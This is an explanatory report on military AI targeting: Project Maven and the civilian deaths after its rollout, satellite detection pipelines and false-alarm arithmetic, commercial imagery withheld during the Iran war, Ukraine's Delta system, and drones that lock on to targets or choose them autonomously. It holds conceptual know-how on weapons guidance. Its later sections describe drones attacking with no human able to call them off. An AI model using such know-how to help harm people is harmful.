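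Maven went from an experiment to a standard tool inside the Pentagon. In 2022 officials began dividing it between the NGA, which took the computer vision, and the Pentagon's new AI office, which took the text functions and paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that a late budget delayed the AI office's part of the transfer. By May 2025 the Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users.

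### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Supporters say better detection will save civilians. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that AI would otherwise have been running on the drone's video. This is hard to accept as stated, because the military had watched the car for hours and misjudged what its driver was doing, and an object detector doesn't assess that.

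Somalia comes closer to a test, because the date Maven arrived there is known and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from them.

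| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the extra deaths come from the increase in strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 extra deaths. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. It compares about nine such strikes with a little over thirty, and a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

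The counts are uncertain. The two periods add up to at least 104 deaths, but an earlier Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gave a minimum of 91 for the entire campaign when it included only reports that Airwars graded "fair" or that US forces had confirmed. The new analysis therefore probably includes some weaker reports, unless Airwars has revised its records. It also isn't always clear who carried out a strike. Local references to "international partners" could mean other forces active in the country, according to an article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign, which is almost certainly too few if even a fraction of the local reports are right.

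Looser rules for strikes are an obvious alternative explanation. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this meant the military no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

The timing supports this explanation. The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, used Airwars data to report 19 strikes in 2016, the highest yearly number up to then. If the two counts are comparable, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017, so the surge was under way before Maven arrived. The algorithms reached Baledogle in December 2017, but the analysts soon disconnected the software, so that date does not mark when anyone began to rely on it.

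Fatal misidentifications could happen without software in these years. A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia, summarised by Pulitzer Center (2023), found that a US task force had mistaken a woman and child for an adult male even though it had followed standard procedures. The strike took place under the looser rules, and the summary doesn't mention AI.

The looser rules could explain most or perhaps all of the rise, but Maven could also have contributed. A detector that finds more possible targets leads to more strikes only if the rules allow them, and looser rules allow more strikes when there are more targets to consider. To separate the effects, researchers would have to know which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

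Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and this conclusion is sound. He does not go as far as claiming that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the same missing records make that claim impossible to check.

### Barisha, 2019

One strike from this period does have a reported link to a Maven detection. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

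Shabibi links this account to Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer who was riding home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

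If Barakat's account is right, the detector worked as its makers intended and correctly marked a vehicle. The fatal judgement was that the people inside were a threat, which computer vision could not establish, so a more accurate detector would have made no difference. The detection still mattered, because without it the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

### The strikes of February 2024

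On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three people. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. This was apparently the first time the US military had publicly tied AI to particular strikes.

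One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. His brother had to identify his remains. The US military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence, but the family says it received no compensation. US counts of the civilians killed that night have varied. An official report in late 2024 listed two civilian deaths as "more likely than not", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, while the review published in mid-2025 acknowledged one.

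When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to al-Rawi's death, a CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If CENTCOM can't tell whether it was, it is hard to see how its investigation could have ruled out AI.

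The answers also weaken one of the better arguments for this kind of software. Supporters of the Maven Smart System told Manson that it could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data so investigators can trace it through the process. That may be technically true, but the hundreds of American civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed did not examine the technology behind the choice of target.

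## Satellite surveillance: how software finds and tracks objects from orbit

The drones that supplied Maven's first videos could circle over one compound for hours, but only where nobody was likely to shoot them down. Satellites can photograph any country, but one in low orbit moves at about 7.6 kilometres a second, so a town stays in view for a few minutes at most. Software has to find a few objects in an enormous number of images, then match sightings of the same object that may be hours apart.

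In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and runs the government's spy satellites. The NGA, which also runs Maven's computer vision, analyses images from these satellites and images it buys from companies.

### What each sensor can and cannot see

| Sensor | What it measures | Works at night | Works through thick cloud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Reflected sunlight | Rarely | No | Camouflage, nets and shadows |
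| Radar | Echoes of the satellite's own microwave pulses | Yes | Yes | Images are hard to interpret |
| Thermal infrared | Heat | Yes | No | Less detail, and cold vehicles blend in |
| Radio-signal | Transmissions from the ground | Yes | Yes | Misses anything that stays silent |

Optical images are the easiest for people to read if the pixels are small enough. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so a 12-metre launcher truck is 40 pixels long. With three-metre pixels, it is four pixels long, and neither a person nor a detector could reliably tell it from a lorry carrying pipes.

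Most radar imaging satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path as if one very long antenna had received them. In the resulting images, metal corners look bright, smooth tarmac looks black, and tall buildings seem to lean towards the satellite. A moving truck can appear beside the road it is driving on, because its motion changes the frequency of the echo and the software treats that change as a difference in position. A detector trained on optical images is nearly useless on radar images, so it has to be trained on labelled radar images.

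Radar can see through clouds, but thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article on Maven, incorrectly says that both radar and infrared can see through clouds. Thermal infrared is more useful for showing recent activity, because an engine stays warm for a while after the driver switches it off.

Satellites that detect radio signals often work in groups. They calculate where a transmission came from by comparing when it reaches each satellite and at what frequency. The calculated position may be off by hundreds of metres or several kilometres. This method doesn't show what is next to the transmitter, and it can't detect a launcher crew that keeps its radio off.

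### From raw image to alert

A command that wants to find the launcher truck that parked beside the warehouses must first request an image. Whitworth (2025) reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that a simplified tool had cut the time to write such a request from 60 minutes to five in exercises.

When the image arrives, software corrects it for sensor flaws, viewing angle and ground height. If the camera was pointed 30 degrees from vertical and the elevation map is wrong by 20 metres, a truck's calculated position shifts by about 12 metres, which could put it in the neighbouring yard.

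The software then cuts the image into tiles and runs a detector on each one. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations, said at a June 2026 conference that computer vision runs first and helps choose which images an analyst opens. The analyst then works out what the objects mean, and those observations go back into the AI systems, according to Dille's report for the news site MeriTalk.

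This saves scarce analysts a lot of searching, but it may hide the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses a new type of launcher, analysts are less likely to open the images that show it and make the corrections that would train the detector to recognize it. The remedy is to have people regularly check a sample of images in which the software found nothing.

Comparing a new image with older ones can remove recurring false alarms, such as a water tank that the detector labels as a launcher every day. It can also reveal a new vehicle even if the detector doesn't recognise the type. But shadows, snow, harvested fields and a misalignment of a pixel or two also look like changes. In July 2026 the NGA asked companies for AI that could detect changes worldwide and help keep its basic geographic data current (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection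 Solutions*). A change alert is only useful if somebody then corrects the records that depend on the old image, which became a central issue after the strike on the school at Minab.

One satellite's detection can also determine where another looks, a practice called "tipping and cueing". A satellite that detects radio signals might pick up a transmission near the warehouses and pass the rough location to a radar satellite due overhead 20 minutes later. If the radar image shows a vehicle and the sky is clear, an optical satellite can take a sharper picture.

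The longer the gap between satellite passes, the larger the area in which a moving object could be. Ten minutes after a pass, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After one minute, the area is only about three square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but governments still want hundreds of satellites instead of a few large ones because more satellites shorten the gap.

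The United States can't yet watch everywhere all the time. At a conference in May 2026, NGA deputy director Brett Markham said some people think it can and added, "I wish that were true", according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

### Following vehicles by their motion

Ground moving target indication is a radar technique that detects vehicles by their motion. In a common design, two antennas record the same patch of ground a fraction of a second apart, and software subtracts one recording from the other. This cancels the echoes from buildings and parked cars but leaves a moving truck visible, because its echo changed between recordings.

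The result is a dot with a position and an estimated speed. The dot disappears if the truck stops, and the radar may miss a truck that is moving slowly or at right angles to its beam. The dot doesn't show whether the truck is carrying missiles, so another sensor has to identify it. If two trucks meet at a crossroads between satellite passes, the software may start following the wrong one.

The US Air Force tracked moving targets from crewed aircraft called JSTARS until it retired the last of them in 2023. The NRO and the Space Force are now developing an orbital version built on the NRO's new constellation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. By May 2026, an NRO press release listed moving-target tracking among the missions the constellation supports. The release shows that the work has moved beyond a proposal,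 but not how well the system can follow one truck in traffic.

### Recognition on board the satellite

A satellite often has to store its images until it passes over a ground station. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, it circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and a single station can receive its signal for about ten minutes at most on each pass. On-board processing reduces this delay by running the detection software in orbit and sending down only the result.

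A 10-gigabyte image takes 80 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second radio link, while a short message with a label and coordinates takes a tiny fraction of a second. Most of the time saved, however, comes from not having to wait for a ground station. A short message can go out immediately through a communications satellite, so the alert may arrive more than an hour before the image would. For an operator with many stations or fast relay links, the saving may be only minutes.

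The NRO (2026) reported that it was applying AI to on-board processing and "real-time recognition", but gave no figure for the time saved. Its director, Chris Scolese, wanted staff to be able to look inside the "black box" of a model and verify its output. On-board processing can make verification harder, because if a satellite sends down only its detections and deletes the images, nobody can check the detections or look for what the software missed.

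Chinese organisations are working on the same technology. In May 2025 a Chinese rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space. The satellites share data through laser links and run an eight-billion-parameter AI model in orbit. The developers plan about 2,800 satellites. The project shows that China can run large models in space, but the developers present it as civilian, so it is not evidence that the country's armed forces use such models to find targets.

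Satellites described as civilian can also have military uses, though. Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which runs the commercial Jilin-1 imaging constellation, has tested on-board recognition of ships and forest fires. In April 2025 the US State Department accused the company of supporting Houthi attacks on American interests with its images, which the company denied. China also launched Yaogan-41, an optical satellite, in December 2023. It stays above the same part of the Earth, so it can watch for large ships in the western Pacific whenever there is daylight and clear sky. China says the satellite is for civilian purposes, such as surveying land and estimating crop yields.

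### What the American agencies run in 2026

The NGA's part of Maven has more than 30,000 active users and produces millions of detections, according to *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (Markham, 2026). The detections reach users through more than 40 software tools belonging to the armed services and regional commands. Commands report that the software has cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases". Tools for jobs such as change detection do about 30% of the agency's basic analytic work.

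The 80% figure is a best case and, like the earlier figures for Maven, measures only speed. But the NGA is under pressure to automate. The amount of data it takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (Bredenkamp, 2026). Unless its number of analysts grows as fast, people will look at a shrinking share of that data.

Some of the NGA's intelligence products already reach readers without an analyst having worked on them. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that Whitworth, then the agency's director, said software fills in the label on these products. The label has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a matrix of the steps a machine performed, so readers can tell whether software analysed the image or only distributed the result.

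Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to have this information so they could ask further questions. He believed no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a label. The label is a sensible precaution, but knowing that a machine made a product doesn't tell a reader how likely the product is to be wrong. An agency spokesperson declined to release the template, so outsiders can't check whether it includes an error rate.

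Whitworth also thought that targeting, warning and navigation safety might need a person to double-check the model's output. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Both statements leave room for judgement about which detections matter, and a routine label on a building may not seem important until a planner uses it months later to develop a target.

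The NRO has added more than 200 satellites in recent years. On 5 December 2026 it launched the 16th batch for its new constellation, according to *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026). The agency expects the constellation to outgrow what human operators can manage, so it wants AI to help plan where each satellite looks, as well as to recognise objects.

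Companies supply much of the rest. Markham reported that an NGA web service gives more than 400,000 users access to commercial imagery and analysis and delivered over 325 million unclassified images in 2025. Under its Luno contracts, the agency also buys finished analysis, such as ship detections. The Space Force makes its own purchases, which have included images of alleged drug traffickers' airstrips and a Chinese naval fleet, according to *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips* (Novelly, 2026), an article on a report by Congress's audit office.

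These overlapping purchases have led to a dispute between the NRO, the NGA and the Space Force over who may buy what. *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained* (Collins, 2026) attributes the dispute to unclear boundaries. It matters for accountability as well as budgets, because if a company's detector mislabels a ship, one agency buys the detection and another puts it on a commander's map, each can reasonably assume that somebody else checked it.

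### A million tiles and a hundred launchers

In the earlier example of launchers among ordinary trucks, false alarms outnumbered correct detections. The problem gets worse in a search from orbit because it covers far more empty ground. Suppose software searches 1,000,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. It detects 95% of the launchers and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other tiles.

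The software finds 95 launchers and misses five. It also raises false alarms on 0.1% of the 999,900 tiles without a launcher, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,095 alerts, 95 are correct, or about 9%. This detector is much better than the one in the earlier example, but the launchers are a hundred times rarer.

The software is still excellent as a search tool. One person spending ten seconds on each of the million tiles would need nearly 2,800 hours. Checking the 1,095 alerts for two minutes each takes about 37 hours, which a small team can do in a day.

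A second sensor can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a radar satellite checks every alert, confirming 90% of the real launchers and wrongly confirming 5% of the false alarms. About 86 real launchers and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% of the remaining alerts are correct. If an analyst then keeps 95% of the real launchers and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about 81 launchers and five false alarms remain, and 94% of the alerts are correct. The process has now missed 19 of the original 100 launchers, including some that these checks discarded.

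This improvement depends on the second sensor making different mistakes from the first. If the false alarms are mostly decoys or crane trucks of the right size and shape, radar might wrongly confirm half of them, and only about 15% of the confirmed alerts would be correct. An analyst who has seen two sensors agree may also be too ready to accept the label.

The real numbers are larger. Whitworth spoke in 2025 of "millions of detects" a day. If 1% of one million daily detections were wrong, that would be 10,000 wrong labels a day. Most would probably do no harm, because nobody acts on most detections, but no analyst could examine them all.

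### Missing error rates

The figures in the example are invented because the agencies don't appear to publish real ones. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven's achievements include "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking. That may be true on some tests, but the claim, like the earlier comparisons of Maven with human analysts, means little without the test conditions.

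In September 2024 the NGA launched a pilot accreditation scheme that examines how developers build and test a model (NGA, 2024). It had accredited two models by May 2025, and a year later it was inviting companies to put theirs through a 90-day process. Accreditation should catch careless development, but a commander can't learn from it how often a model will be wrong over a particular valley in winter.

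A joint evaluation by inspectors in February 2026 found that the NGA had made significant progress in integrating Maven but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The inspectors assessed how well the agency had fielded the software, not how often it is right. The evaluation contains classified information, and the DoD Office of Inspector General offers no redacted version. In March 2026 the NGA's inspectors also began reviews of the agency's support to targeting and to the regional commands, whose objectives are classified.

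Soldiers may also not be told how uncertain a detection is. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* describes a tender for software that must give analysts confidence scores to guide their corrections. That is good practice, but Whitworth described a field system that also sends detections to handheld devices used by everyone from a brigade commander to members of a platoon. He didn't say whether the scores are included. A soldier who sees only a symbol on a map can't tell a confirmed launcher from one of the thousand false alarms.

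### Images of Iran withheld in 2026

Journalists and human rights groups can't see the military's images, so they depend heavily on commercial ones to check official accounts of a strike. During the Iran war, American companies withheld many of these images. Planet Labs, a Californian firm that photographs much of the Earth's land every day, first delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. In March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Its main American competitor, Vantor, was also delaying or blocking images of the Middle East by 10 March, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026).

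On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the company was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. According to the company's statement in The Jerusalem Post (2026), the government asked them to act "voluntarily". Planet applied the hold to images taken since 9 March and expected it to last until the conflict ended. Those terms excluded images from the first nine days of the war.

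Planet argued that adversaries could use fresh images to attack American and allied forces and civilians. This is a serious reason for a short delay, since a picture of aircraft parked at a base could help Iran aim a missile. It is a weaker reason for withholding all images indefinitely, because aircraft move within hours and a destroyed building remains evidence for months. Recent images could still show Iran which of its strikes had hit, but Planet could review images case by case, withholding those and releasing pictures of bombed homes.

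There is also some reason to doubt the word "voluntarily". The US government licenses these companies, is one of their largest customers, and was fighting the war that the images would document. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes the effect on reporters. The expert interviewed in Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* feared that the decision would encourage similar restrictions later.

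Governments have limited commercial images before. In 2001 the United States bought up images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then almost the only commercial satellite whose images were sharp enough to be useful. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site, argues that this would no longer work because there are now too many suppliers. American regulators had already relaxed a special limit on the sharpness of images of Israel after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries were selling sharper ones.

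Foreign suppliers make a complete blackout harder, but they may follow their own governments' wishes, charge more than a newsroom can pay, or lack an image from the right day. Europe's Sentinel-2 images are free, but their pixels are 10 metres across at best. The images can show that a large building has gone, but not which vehicles were parked outside before the strike.

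## Ukraine and Russia since 2022: battlefield data and drones that complete their own attacks

Ukraine's army also uses commercial satellite images, but small drones give it a much closer view of the front. Their video goes into Delta, the software Ukrainian forces use to share what they know about the enemy. Both sides jam each other's drones heavily, so engineers have added software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. By 2026 Ukrainian investigators were finding Russian attack drones that had cameras and computers but no antenna for a pilot to steer them.

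### One map from many sources

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews and mostly describes 2024, explains where Delta's data comes from. Satellites and high-flying drones provide wide views, and small quadcopters provide close ones. Soldiers send chat messages, civilians report what they see, and Ukrainian units intercept Russian conversations. Together, these sources produce tens of terabytes a day. Almost every unit commander can see the combined data as a digital map on a phone or tablet.

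Suppose a soldier mentions a Russian truck in a chat channel that receives thousands of messages a day. A program called Griselda extracts the vehicle and its location from the text and puts them on the map. Before anyone fires, a drone crew flies over to confirm the report on camera and streams the video through Vezha, Delta's video module. Several people can watch the stream at once and log the truck with a screenshot, and a strike unit can then attack it.

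A similar system, Zvook, uses a network of microphones that cost about $500 a station to listen for drones and missiles, and usually puts a detection on the map within 12 seconds. CSIS reports a 1.6% false-positive rate for Zvook but doesn't explain how it was measured. The American agencies don't publish false-positive rates for their image detectors.

### How software labels the video

The video software, Avengers, began in 2022 as a volunteer project. The team labelled footage from fixed cameras beside main roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in it. The models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because the new footage came from drones at changing heights and angles.

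The team then wrote common rules for labelling, which Maven's first volunteers had lacked. It also built a test set that shares no footage with the training data. This set shows the same tank in different colours, hidden in bushes and covered by an anti-drone net. The developers train many small models, each for a particular drone or type of image, instead of one large model. The small models are more accurate on their own kind of footage and run on cheaper chips.

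The software helps decide which live video streams get attention, giving footage of moving vehicles priority over footage of an empty field. People still did most of the classifying and logging in 2024. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine now says that Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time and analyses more than 100,000 streams a month, but it doesn't say how many of the labels are wrong.

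Avengers may also analyse only a small part of the video. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. If the ministry counts streams the same way in its figure for Avengers, the system analyses under 5% of them. That would fit the team's earlier practice of reserving computing power for high-altitude or blurry footage that people find hard to read.

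Delta's use has grown quickly. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that in August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* gives his count for the following two months. The daily averages below are partly calculated from the official totals.

| Period | Official count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Targets destroyed using Delta | More than 2,000 |
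| August to October 2025 | 130,000 targets destroyed or damaged, 25% of them personnel | About 2,100 |
| January 2026 | 105,798 confirmed drone strikes | About 3,400 |
| June 2026 | 200,218 confirmed drone strikes | About 6,700 |

These counts don't measure how much AI contributed. They include strikes on shelters and, in 2026, enemy drones shot down. Some of the increase may also come from better record-keeping. Units have good reason to record everything because they earn points for each confirmed hit, and a new module replaced paper reports in early 2026.

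The best-known speed figure comes from Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323* (October 2025), which reports that Delta detects equipment in 2.2 seconds. This is the time the software takes to produce a label and excludes any time a person spends checking it.

### How a drone finishes an attack

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers by radio. Jammers drown out the signal, and hills or trees can block it as the drone descends, so the link often fails just before impact. Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch, usually several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*.

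A pilot can fly a short-range drone to its target by hand, but long-range drones normally rely on satellite navigation, which jamming also disrupts. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes the ministry's solution, in which an on-board camera films roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software matches them with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position.

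When a possible target comes into view, the pilot marks it on the screen. On newer drones the software has already drawn a square round it, and the pilot only has to confirm. The on-board computer stores what that patch of the image looks like. In each new frame it searches for the best match, starting near the last position, and updates the stored picture as the target grows larger. It steers the drone to keep the match in the centre of the frame. Ukrainian developers call this "pixel lock". Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies were working on drones with machine vision.

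Once the drone has locked on to a target, it no longer needs the pilot and carries on even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that can lock on from one kilometre away. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds, during which a truck on a good road could travel 300 metres.

Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer see the video, call off the attack or pick another target. Nobody will notice if the tank turns out to be an inflatable decoy, a bus pulls up beside it or its crew tries to surrender. The tracker can also switch from the chosen vehicle to a similar object next to it. It only compares patterns of pixels, so it can't assess whether the attack is still lawful.

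A person selects the target for a drone with this kind of lock, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and homing missiles have worked on a similar principle for decades. But much depends on what that person saw before confirming. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier praised the software in Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *Found it, hit it* because it can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it even if the pilot can't see it. This is useful for hitting a hidden tank, but it also means that the pilot may be approving the square without having recognised the target.

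### What the hit rates measure

CSIS puts the success rate at about 10% to 20% for drones that people steer all the way and 70% to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, though its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to eight times.

The estimates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who sell the software. CSIS also notes that a "hit" often means landing within a reasonable radius of the target rather than on a chosen point. A large improvement is still plausible, because a drone that would have been lost to jamming now has a chance of reaching its target.

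Pilots disagree about how good the software is. One with the callsign Mex told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without it. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit tried were "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles poorly on uneven ground. The two may well have used different products, and quality varies between companies and versions.

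Ihor Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets and the CSIS figure of 70% to 80% measure different tasks. Matviyuk's estimate is for software finding a target by itself, often under camouflage. The CSIS figure is for reaching the target, usually after a person has found it. A drone with a 50% chance of finding a target and a 75% chance of then hitting it would succeed about 38% of the time. This is only a rough illustration because the numbers come from different people and years, but it suggests why Ukrainian forces usually have a person find the target. Nobody seems to publish how often these drones hit the wrong thing.

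### The Hornet

Software guidance was still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, when it built nearly two million drones in total. According to the website Trench Art, software guidance spread widely on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

The American-developed Hornet is the best-known of the longer-range models. It is made of polystyrene, costs about $6,000 and carries 4.5 kilograms, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.

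It is less clear what the Hornet's operators still decide. Janes describes a system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement", while RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes drones that home in semi-autonomously. Video from one Ukrainian brigade shows a red square around a truck, but the square could be a request for approval or just a display of what the software has already chosen. The same drone might work either way depending on its settings.

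Hornets search for and attack trucks on supply roads in occupied Ukraine, where civilians also drive. As at Barisha, software can mark a vehicle without showing whether it is a threat.

### Russian drones without antennas

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks. This account came from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

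Several pieces of evidence support it. The drone was flying with about five others, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones, but no antennas. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it contained terrain images for navigation and code listing the types of object the drone should recognise and attack.

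Most of this evidence would also fit a less autonomous weapon. A drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna, and one that navigates by landmarks needs a camera, a computer and terrain images. Vector, a German-made reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses with human operators, carries a computer from the same Nvidia family. Only a drone that selects its own target would need a list of target types, so the list is stronger evidence than the module, which Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

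Outsiders have not been able to examine that list. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. There is good evidence, then, that Russia was testing drones that pick their final target, and the drone that killed them was probably one of these. The claim that it was aiming for the propane tanks is an inference.

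If the account is right, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although it acted autonomously only within a small area that people had chosen. They had sent it to a petrol station in a city, so people still made the most important decision. The drone also seems to have killed by hitting a wall on the way, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved anyone.

Claims about other Russian drones are weaker. On 16 March 2026 a drone came down near the Independence Monument in Kyiv. Interfax-Ukraine's *Lancet downed in central Kyiv likely equipped with AI* (2026) cited the trade publication Defense Express, which assessed that the drone was a new version of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, and had "highly probably" used AI to find targets. Kyiv Post reported that by early afternoon Ukrainian officials were denying it was a Lancet.

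On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with 35 jet-powered drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported ten deaths, while President Volodymyr Zelensky reported eight. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) cites research by the Ukrainian groups AIN and Molfar, which found that these drones guide themselves and that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. Their computers can cost as little as $100.

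Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, argues that Russia attacked by day to test and calibrate its optical guidance, though he also mentions frightening people in the streets as a possible reason. Cameras work better in daylight, but drones are also easier to shoot down then, so Russia presumably had some reason for the choice. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, told Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, that drones that lose their target now strike wherever they happen to be. Such strikes could kill people even if the drone's software never recognised anything.

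### Has anyone fielded drones that choose people?

By early December 2026, there was good evidence that both sides had tested drones that choose targets of some kind, but no solid public evidence that either had fielded drones that choose human targets without approval. This was still a big change from June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found only limited AI functions on either side's drones.

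The only direct claim that such drones have deliberately killed people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts his claim that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in what he called "Terminator mode". The claim describes a single trial, and the evidence for it is weak. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, the account became public only in June 2026, about two years later, and Small Wars Journal cites no video or second witness.

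The evidence for Ukrainian tests in occupied Crimea is stronger, because Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledged them just after losing his job as defence minister. Meduza reports that the systems select targets independently and that nobody has reported any deaths. Fedorov's account doesn't establish whether people were among the intended targets.

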